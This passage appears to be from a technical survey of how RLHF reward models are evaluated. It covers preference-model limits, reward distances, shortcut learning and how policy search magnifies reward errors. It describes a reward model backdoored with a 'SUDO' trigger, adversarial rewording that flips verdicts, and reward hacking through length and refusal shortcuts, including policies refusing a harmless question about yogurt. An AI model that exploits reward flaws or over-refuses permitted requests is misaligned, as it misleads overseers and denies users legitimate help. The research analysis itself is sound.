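Enough votes on enough pairs determine every difference between the scores for a prompt, and so determine the scores up to one added constant per prompt. When each output is a complete answer, this constant does not matter because it changes every policy's average score by the same amount.

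If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards from the three-output example, they prefer the middle output to the worst 71% of the time, the best to the middle 52% and the best to the worst 73%. For the same pairs, the reward model predicts 52%, 71% and 73%. On these noisy choices, both the true reward and the reward model reach the accuracy ceiling of 66%, but the log loss is 0.625 for the true reward and 0.675 for the reward model. Log loss can therefore reveal an error in preference strength that accuracy misses, as long as choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

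One requirement is that people make enough inconsistent choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider an agent choosing between a safe action worth 0 and a risky action with equal chances of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is better on average if the prize is worth 11, but the safe action is better if it is worth 9. People who always chose the better outcome would prefer winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so their choices could not show which action is right. Inconsistent choices provide the missing information because people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value.

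Simulations gave mixed results on how reliable this information is. In ten tasks with risky squares worth either 100 or −1,000, rewards learned from noisy choices always led to a near-optimal policy, while rewards learned from noiseless choices never did. When the squares were worth either 1,000 or −50, neither kind of choice led to a near-optimal policy in any of the ten tasks.

The formula also assumes a particular shape of noise. If people prefer one improvement 90% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, the second improvement is 3.1 times as large as the first under logistic noise, but 2.4 times as large under Gaussian noise, as in the Thurstone model. The two models hardly differ near an even split, so the choice of noise matters most for the clearest preferences.

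A more serious problem is that the amount of noise may vary between comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling mistake and dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in each case, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two corrections equal value. Vote shares depend on how easily people can see a difference as well as how much it matters to them.

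### When people want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a value that everyone shares, but people may disagree because an output is good for some and bad for others. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 if a chatbot gives answer A instead of answer B, and the other 40% lose 10. Always predicting A is right 60% of the time, which is the accuracy ceiling. A Bradley–Terry model that scores A higher by 0.41 also predicts the 60% share exactly, so its log loss is as low as possible. But the average effect of choosing A is

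$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$$

and average welfare favours B. If the minority lost only 0.1, the average would be +0.56 and would favour A. The votes would be the same in both cases, so no number of comparisons between A and B could tell them apart.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example about a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. The user's income is hidden context, the paper's term for information that affects people's choices but that the reward model never receives.

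Like Munos and colleagues, they prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their average win rates, a voting rule called Borda count. With two outputs this is majority rule, but with more it can disagree with both the majority and average welfare. In one of their simulations, outputs are numbers between 0 and 1. An output below 0.8 is worth that number to everyone, while an output of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. Average welfare therefore rises steadily up to 1. But an output of 1 wins only 55% of its comparisons, while one just below 0.8 wins about 90%. The learned scores closely followed the win rates.

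Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the order matches average welfare if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each output independently, under mild conditions on the variation's distribution. Outputs that help one group at the expense of another break this condition. They also prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot guarantee the right order.

But average welfare may not be the intended objective. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a designer might reasonably choose majority rule instead. Designers who use standard training make this choice without noticing. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, since exaggerating a rival's faults can help their favourite.

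Their remedy, which Fang and colleagues' Gaussian reward model also uses, is to predict a distribution of scores for each output. They trained several models on a mixture of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, without labeling which were which. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One model ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time using its ordinary scores, but only 13.4% of the time using the low end of each answer's distribution. Its accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with either method.

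### One set of choices, two reward functions

In tasks with several steps, researchers must also decide what people are comparing when they choose between two paths. Knox and colleagues taught fifty people the rules of a task in which a delivery van moves around a grid, then asked them to choose between pairs of short paths, usually three moves long. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks.

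The usual assumption is that people prefer the path that collects more reward. The alternative is that they prefer the path with less regret, which here means how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. (This is a property of a path, unlike policy regret.) When moves have certain results, it equals

$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward collected} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward an agent could still earn from a given position. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first has collected more reward so far, but the second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer the second.

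The researchers fitted a reward function under each assumption to the same 1,437 choices from their first round of data collection, then computed the best policy for each reward function. On a scale where an optimal policy scores 1 and one that moves at random scores 0, the policy from the reward-collected assumption scored −12.7 and the policy from the regret assumption scored 0.999.

The failure came from the constant that Bradley–Terry probabilities leave undetermined. If the reward for every move is −1, the van should reach its destination quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every move, the van gets +1 per move for as long as it stays on the road, so it may do best never to arrive. In a comparison between two paths of three moves, this change adds 6 to both totals and cancels out. Under the reward-collected assumption, the two reward functions assign identical probabilities to every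 such choice, so neither accuracy nor log loss can distinguish them.

More choices of the same kind would not have helped, but a second round of comparisons did. Some of these included paths that ended early, with the reward after the end fixed at zero. With all 1,812 choices, both assumptions led to near-optimal policies. Removing only the comparisons with early endings brought back the −12.7. With small samples of the full data, the regret assumption still produced near-optimal policies more often.

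Knox and colleagues also tested how well each assumption predicts held-out choices. They used the task's actual rewards, with one scaling factor fitted to the data, so this was a test of the assumptions about how people choose, not of the learned rewards. The log loss was 0.620 for reward collected and 0.573 for regret, compared with 0.693 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to the recorded choice was 54% for reward collected and 56% for regret. Better prediction did go with better policies here, but the difference in prediction was too small to suggest the gap between −12.7 and 0.999. Regret doesn't fully explain the choices either, since a formula that weighted the start, the reward collected and the end separately reached a log loss of 0.548.

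How researchers ask also affects what people compare. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that training people to use one of these criteria brought their choices closer to it, and that changing only the wording of the question sometimes did too. They note that the criteria largely coincide when a language model gives a single complete answer. The distinction matters more for agents that work through many steps.

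### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If predictions cannot settle whether a reward function is right, one could compare it with the true reward directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this purpose called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes potential shaping, a kind of bonus that an agent receives on entering a state and gives back on leaving it, which never changes the best policy. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

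$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. For a single prompt, standardising only removes the constant. In the three-output example, weighting the outputs equally gives a correlation of 0.65 and a distance of 0.42, although the reward model's accuracy is 100%. Weighting them by the starting policy's probabilities gives a distance of 0.48, so the result depends on how the outputs are weighted.

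Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits policy regret, provided that the transitions used in the comparison cover those that the best policies would make. The limit also applies in new environments, which testing a trained policy cannot guarantee. For example, suppose the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent chooses correctly whenever A is available, but if only B and C are available, it chooses C, which the user likes least.

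Skalse and colleagues argue that this guarantee measures regret against the wrong quantity. EPIC's limit on regret depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good. A policy can therefore lose most of the achievable gain even when the EPIC distance is small. They also show that two rewards can rank all policies identically in every environment and still have an EPIC distance above zero.

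Each distance in their own family, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is defined for a particular environment. It removes every difference between two rewards that doesn't affect how they rank policies there, rescales both rewards and measures the remaining gap. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. It also gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no lower limit, and Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance could give one for arbitrary environments, because in some environments actions make no difference.

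The three-output example shows how much true reward can be lost in the worst case. The reward model gives the same average score to a policy that always produces the middle output and one that produces the best output 10% of the time and the worst 90% of the time. The average true reward is 0.9 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second. Moving from the first to the second would therefore lose 80% of the full range of true reward without lowering the reward model's average score, though training would not necessarily make that move.

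In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret. The comparable version of STARC reached 0.856, and a different choice of formula for measuring size and distance raised this to 0.873. In larger environments these distances have to be estimated, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose real distance is zero, although the estimates did put five reward functions in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that EPIC becomes unreliable when the data cover few of the possible transitions, and that STARC needs estimates of future reward that can take about as much computation as training a policy.

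The main obstacle is that all these distances require the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models with one another and giving more trust to large groups that agree, but models trained on the same kind of comparisons could easily share errors about how strongly one outcome is preferred to another.

### Learning how strong preferences are

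Another approach is to ask labelers how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and gathered more than 25,000 such judgements. These took only about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. They then trained a model to fit score differences to the stated amounts by minimising squared error. On held-out judgements, its error was 56% smaller than that of a model trained on order alone. Some of that gap may come from units, since scores fitted to choices are not measured in money. They also report that using the judgements in training improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

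One part of their argument against the Bradley–Terry model is less convincing. They found that the stated amounts cluster more tightly around zero than a logistic distribution would, and count this against the model. But the model assumes logistic noise within each comparison, and the strengths of different comparisons could have any distribution.

Measuring preferences in money does not solve the problem of combining different people's preferences either. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers made labelers comparable by dividing each person's amounts by the typical spread of those amounts. This treats everyone as caring equally overall, so it could hide a minority with far more at stake. Their theorems concern only one set of preferences, the developer's.

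*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of preferences from information that projects may already have, such as response times, agreement among annotators or labels like "slight" and "clear". The method sorts comparisons by one of these signals, often within a single annotator's work, and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. Only the order of the signals matters, so a slow annotator's times need not be comparable with a fast one's.

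They also propose using the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between outputs, ignoring which output scores higher. This tests whether a model has learned the strength of preferences, separately from their order. For the three pairs in the opening example, the correlation is −0.32, despite the perfect ranking. Like EPIC and STARC, the measure requires the true reward, so it is mainly useful in simulations.

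On MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, using annotator agreement to measure preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Using the annotators' stated strength instead raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times did not help. Some of the method's benefit may come from training effects unrelated to preference strength, because even random strength rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test set, though not on RewardBench 2.

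Agreement is also a poor guide to importance. Like a vote share, it cannot distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous medical advice, or show that 40% of people stand to lose ten times what the others gain. In small simulated control tasks, Kaufmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in the true reward to measure preference strength. The resulting policies were generally better than those trained on ordinary comparisons, but many of the performance differences were within the margin of error.

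## Correct predictions made for the wrong reasons

A reward model can predict a choice correctly without detecting what made the chosen output better. If longer answers usually win in the training data, a model can do well by scoring length. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. This one fails on data where longer answers aren't usually better. A held-out split doesn't expose it, because the held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so longer answers usually win there too.

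### A shortcut with 90% accuracy

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to factual questions, and people always prefer the answer with more useful facts. The number of useful facts then serves as the true reward.

| Answer | Useful facts | Length | Share of the policy's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 2 | 100 words | 18 in 37 |
| Full | 4 | 200 words | 18 in 37 |
| Padded | 0 | 300 words | 1 in 37 |

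The developers draw pairs of answers from this policy and ask people which answer is better whenever the two are of different kinds. In 90% of these comparisons, one answer is brief and the other is full, and the longer answer is better. In the other 10%, one answer is padded, and the longer answer is worse. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer is therefore 90% accurate on both the training pairs and the held-out pairs. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of that accuracy.

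An accuracy of 90% would reveal a problem if the developers knew that the ceiling was 100%. They rarely know the ceiling because real annotators disagree, so 90% would look excellent.

Best-of-$n$ selection with this reward model keeps the longest answer.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the longest is padded | Average useful facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 16 | 35% | 2.6 |
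| 64 | 83% | 0.7 |

Having the reward model choose from four sampled answers helps, because the longest is usually a full answer. With 64 samples, at least one will probably be padded, and the reward model will choose it. Policy-gradient training would also produce padded answers if the drift penalty were weak enough, since they score highest.

Another reward model might estimate the number of facts, with enough random error in each score that its accuracy on pairs is also about 90%. But if the errors were independent and normally distributed, it would pick a full answer from 64 about 99% of the time.

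### Why this is not a lack of expressiveness

The count of useful facts is one number per answer, so an ordinary score can represent it. The network that learned to score by length might well have been able to count facts too, but length fits most of the comparisons and is easier to detect. A preference model that compares two answers directly could learn the same shortcut, so a more expressive model would not fix the problem. Adding more comparisons in which the longer answer is worse might fix it.

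This kind of mistake is also called causal confusion, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes as dependence on spurious correlations in the training data. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published an early systematic study of the problem in reward models, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward, and trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons that agreed with that reward. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

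| Task | Reward model's held-out accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the problem was in the rewards, not the policy training. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data. But in the training data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, and a spinning arm moves far faster than anything in that data.

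In the feeding task, nearly every training example brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a smaller signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two distances are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head.

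Tien and colleagues found that larger reward models did not reliably lead to better policies, as one would expect if the problem was which rule the models learned. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed.

Another of their experiments did involve a limit on what the model could represent. When the reward model for feeding received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. With that information, it succeeded 97% of the time. More training data could not have closed this gap, because the model could not learn to score something that its inputs left out.

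In experiments with imperfect preferences, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. The EPIC distance between learned and true rewards helps explain why. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from noiseless ones over the situations in the training data, but further from it over the situations that the robots reached during policy training.

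### Equally accurate models that disagree

If several rules fit the comparisons about equally well, arbitrary details of training can determine which one a model learns. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Training reliably produces models that do well on held-out data, but those models behave differently from one another on other data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Their held-out accuracies were nearly equal, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

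When the researchers used the reward models to select from the same 16 candidate outputs, two models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for chatbot answers. Some of these disagreements may have been between outputs of similar quality. But models from other pretraining runs also gave the selected outputs much lower scores than the model that had selected them. During policy-gradient training, the models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the drift penalty was weak.

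Developers can use such disagreement as a warning, or combine several reward models so that errors unique to one model count for less. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combinations guided policies better than single models did, particularly when the combined models came from different pretraining runs. But the combined models also shared some errors. Policies trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long, and policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

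*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. A large enough group of models leads to the policy for the true reward if their errors cancel out on average, but to the policy for the biased reward if they share a bias, such as a preference for length.

### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

Generative reward models write out the reasons for their verdicts, so researchers can check those reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues did this in *R-Align* (February 2026) for two models with almost the same accuracy, the general language model Qwen3-14B and the specialised reward model RRM-32B. Their measure, which they call spurious correctness, is the share of a model's correct verdicts for which its reasons miss what decided the comparison.

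| Test set | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one illustration, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model compares a sympathetic reply with a clinical one. It correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply's bulleted list is easier to scan. If that is the real reason for its choice, a policy could earn the same reward with an unsympathetic bulleted list.

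Lai and colleagues then trained the same starting policy, Qwen3-8B, with each reward model. An answer received +1 if the reward model ranked it above a reference answer and −1 otherwise, and answers much longer than the reference also received −1. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on separate benchmarks of science, coding, instruction following and conversation, while the benchmark scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

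This is strong evidence that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in the guidance they provide. It is weaker evidence that unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the two reward models also differ in size and training. A further experiment varied the training of a single model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Unsound reasons | Policy's average on eight benchmarks |
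| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reward model more accurate but its reasons worse, as one would expect if it had learned more shortcuts. The resulting policy still scored 0.3 points above the starting policy's average of 53.9. Training on reasons as well, the method the paper proposes, gave the best policy. Its gains over the starting policy came entirely from conversational benchmarks, while its scores in mathematics, science and coding fell slightly.

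Lai and colleagues also define a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons on which a model gives both the right verdict and sound reasons. Across their reward models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy performance, depending on the test set, while fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of that difference comes from one model, RRM-32B. The paper lists full policy results for the six other reward models, and the correlations calculated from those results are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the stronger correlation, but six models are too few to establish a difference of that size.

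The measure of soundness is also imperfect, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each model's reasons matched them. It based the HelpSteer3 reasons on human reviewers' comments, but for the other two test sets it saw only which answer was correct and had to supply a justification. A Chatbot Arena voter may have picked an answer because it was longer, and Gemini would then have given a better-sounding reason for the vote.

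The grading instructions also reject vague reasons, so a model that gives brief explanations can look unsound even if it detected the right thing. There may also be several good reasons to prefer one response over another, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. Their check against human judgement covered only 53 verdicts, all from Qwen3-14B, and gave an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.90. A written explanation also may not be what produced the verdict.

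Some support comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the critiques of several language models with those of HelpSteer3's human reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a small specialised reward model for 44%. In mathematics, these models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to lucky guesses, which are more likely in a comparison, with only two possible answers, than in a mathematical problem, which usually has many.

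They also tested how well language models can judge critiques, using 49 cases they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged a critique directly and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human reviewer's. The higher accuracy depended on having a human-written critique to compare against.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

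Ordinary reward models give a score without reasons, but researchers can still test what the score depends on. Rewording a response without changing its meaning should not change which response in a pair scores higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) tested this on pairs from a public dataset about harmless behaviour. One of the models tested was the standard 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

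The researchers found the words that most affected a model's scores and asked GPT-4o to rephrase the text at those points. They repeated the process until the verdict flipped, up to 15 times. This reversed 41% of the Skywork model's correct verdicts. A simpler method reversed 36% by adding praise to the worse answer and a warning to the better one, such as that it might be harmful or misleading.

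These are worst-case figures, because the researchers searched for changes that would reverse the reward model's verdicts. Random paraphrases would presumably reverse far fewer. Some of the changes may also have affected quality. In one published example, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to cope with stress became a breezy one that opened with "Wow", and a person might also have rated it lower. But training a policy also involves a search for high scores, so worst cases matter more when a reward model guides training than when it predicts preferences.

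Other researchers had deliberately poisoned the most accurate of the four reward models on this dataset, which scored 73.9%. About 10% of its training data trained it to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained the word "SUDO". Adding that word flipped 92.5% of its correct predictions. An ordinary held-out set contains no such prompts, so the model's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

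*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the reversals to features that predict preferences in the training data but easily fail when the wording changes. The researchers separated the Skywork model's internal activity into thousands of simpler components and trained a classifier on them to tell rephrased pairs from originals. It was right 94.6% of the time when GPT-4o did the rephrasing but only 72.5% when Claude did, so it had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

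Rewording tests are easy to run because they don't require knowing the true reward, but they only catch shortcuts that depend on wording. The length-only model from the first example would pass almost every time, because replacing words with synonyms hardly changes the length of an answer.

### A harmlessness score that rewarded needless refusals

A recent case shows a shortcut that wording tests would probably miss. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained policies to balance several objectives, including helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model not used in training gave them low ones.

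A likely explanation is that refusals usually won in the reward model's training comparisons, because many of the prompts asked for something harmful. The rules "refuse" and "avoid harm" favor the same answer to a request for bomb-making instructions and differ only on innocent questions. Lee and colleagues did not see the problem on another dataset, BeaverTails, and they point out that its prompts are genuinely harmful, so refusing is correct. A reward model that relied on this shortcut would therefore have scored well on a test set made of such prompts.

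Even BeaverTails may be less clear-cut than that. One of its prompts asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. When all the weight was on harmlessness, the policy refused to answer, although hunting is legal in many places. The reward models were small and old, built on GPT-2, so the case illustrates how the failure happens but is weak evidence of how often current models have it.

### Tests that hold style fixed

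Developers who suspect a shortcut can build a test where it fails. Liu and colleagues did this for length and formatting in *RM-Bench*, which presents right and wrong answers in several styles. A model that judged answers only by length would score nearly 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and nearly 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be about 50%, the same as guessing, although it scored 90% on the held-out pairs in the opening example.

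Real reward models fall between this pattern and equal accuracy at all three levels. The leading model in the original 2024 results scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones, and slightly below chance on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics and coding, it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%, so in those subjects it usually gave a well-presented wrong answer a higher reward than a plain correct one.

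A model can also score well on hard comparisons by favouring plainer answers. SOLAR-10.7B, another model in the same results, apparently did this, scoring 69.4% on hard comparisons and only 57.5% on easy ones. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score highest on the hard set. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better measure of reliance on style. Normal accuracy better measures whether a model can recognise a correct answer when style gives no help, and SOLAR's was 67.6%, well below the leader's.

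Of the test set's 441 safety prompts, 157 only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct answer to these is a helpful reply rather than a refusal, so a reward model that had learned to favour refusals would fail them.

Liu and colleagues checked whether results on their test, *RM-Bench*, correlate more strongly with policy performance than results on *RewardBench* do. They used four reward models, each trained on a different dataset, and the policies trained with them. The correlation with policy performance in mathematics, coding and safety was 0.55 for *RM-Bench* and 0.21 for *RewardBench*. With only four reward models, neither figure was statistically significant. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for coding, explaining that code tends to have a consistent style. This choice could have favoured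 *RM-Bench*.

The main limitation of style-controlled accuracy is that it only tests for shortcuts someone has already thought of. *RM-Bench* varies length and Markdown formatting, so a high score is good evidence that a reward model doesn't depend on those. It isn't evidence about whether the model depends on flattery, a confident tone or a closing sentence that calls the answer safe and helpful. Developers can also train on pairs that vary length and formatting, which may remove those two shortcuts but leave others that nobody has tested.

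## What happens to errors when a policy searches for high scores

A reward model's errors matter more once a policy searches for high scores, because the search tends to select outputs whose scores are too high. Scores can be too high because the model relies on a shortcut, such as length, or because of random noise. The harm depends on how large the errors are and which outputs they affect, but accuracy measures only how often they reverse the order of a pair. In one idealised case, however, accuracy is enough to predict exactly how much a policy will gain.

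### When accuracy predicts the gain

Suppose the true rewards of the starting policy's outputs follow a normal distribution, and the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and true reward. Draw two outputs at random, and let $D$ be the difference between their true rewards and $S$ the difference between their scores, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Then

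$$S = \rho D + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$$

where $W$ is a standard normal variable independent of $D$. The reward model is right when $D$ and $S$ have the same sign.

Now plot $D$ and $W$ as a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. $D$ changes sign across one line through the origin and $S$ across another, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos\rho$. The signs differ in two opposite wedges of that angle, so the error rate is $2\arccos(\rho)/2\pi$. This gives

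$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, set up the same problem as an integral and solved it numerically.

The correlation $\rho$ also determines the gain from best-of-$n$ selection. If an output scores $s$ points above average, its true reward is on average only $\rho^2 s$ above average, and the rest of the difference is noise. The scores are also $1/\rho$ times as spread out as the true rewards. Multiplying the two factors gives a true gain of $\rho$ times what a perfect model would achieve.

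| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Share of the gain in score that is real | True gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.45 | 21% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 79% | 1.57 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 1.77 |

Searching 16 outputs with a 75%-accurate model gains about as much true reward as searching six with a perfect model. Half of the apparent improvement is not real, but the true reward keeps growing with the number of outputs $n$, roughly as $\rho\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the search would never need to stop early. A more accurate model is also always better.

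The formula applies to random pairs of the starting policy's outputs, labeled according to the true reward. For the same correlation, accuracy would be higher on pairs with obvious differences and lower on pairs with noisy labels.

### A rare flaw

Suppose instead that the scores are right, except that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above everything else. Flawed outputs have a true reward 10 standard deviations below average. The reward model gets a random pair wrong only if exactly one of the two outputs is flawed. This happens 0.2% of the time, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A test set of 2,000 pairs would contain about four mistakes, which developers could easily take for labelling errors.

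Best-of-$n$ selection picks a flawed output whenever it draws one, which has probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

| Outputs drawn | Chance of picking a flawed output | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 16 | 2% | 1.58 |
| 32 | 3% | 1.69 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.58 |
| 256 | 23% | −0.07 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.13 |

As $n$ grows further, the chance approaches 100%. The noisy model with 90% accuracy does better than this one at $n = 16$, with a gain of 1.68. Its gain rises to 3.08 at $n = 1{,}000$. The more accurate reward model gives the worse policy because its few errors are in the outputs the search is most likely to select.

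### How far a search can magnify an error

Best-of-$n$ selection can return an output only if it draws that output at least once. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting policy's probability of producing $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ is the probability after selection, then

$$\pi_n(y) \le n\,\pi_0(y)$$

The same limit holds for any group of outputs. If the reward model makes serious errors on a group that has probability $\varepsilon$ under the starting policy, that group has probability at most $n\varepsilon$ after selection.

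Held-out accuracy therefore gives only a weak guarantee. Each output in a pair drawn from the new policy can be up to $n$ times as common as before, so the error rate on such pairs is at most $n^2$ times the original. For the model with 99.8% accuracy, best-of-4 can raise the error rate from 0.2% to at most 3.2%. For a model with 75% accuracy, the limit is 100% at $n = 2$, so it guarantees nothing.

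Developers could also look for the flaw directly. If they check $m$ random outputs and find no flaw, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/m$. To keep the chance that best-of-$n$ selects a flawed output below 1%, they would need to check about $300n$ outputs, which is 19,200 for best-of-64 and 300,000 for best-of-1,000.

Policy-gradient training has no such built-in limit. Without a drift penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring output every time, however rare it was at the start. With a penalty, the outcome depends on its strength $\beta$. Suppose the scores of ordinary outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the flawed output scores 6. The best policy gives the flawed output 20% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 96% if $\beta = 0.5$.

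The KL divergence used in the penalty is an average over outputs, so it only loosely limits how much more likely a rare output can become. Best-of-6 selection has a KL divergence of at most 0.96 from the starting policy and picks the flawed output 0.6% of the time. Another policy with the same KL divergence could produce that output 21% of the time.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely unlikely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, as it does for financial returns. The paper proves that if a starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores whose KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily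 close to zero.

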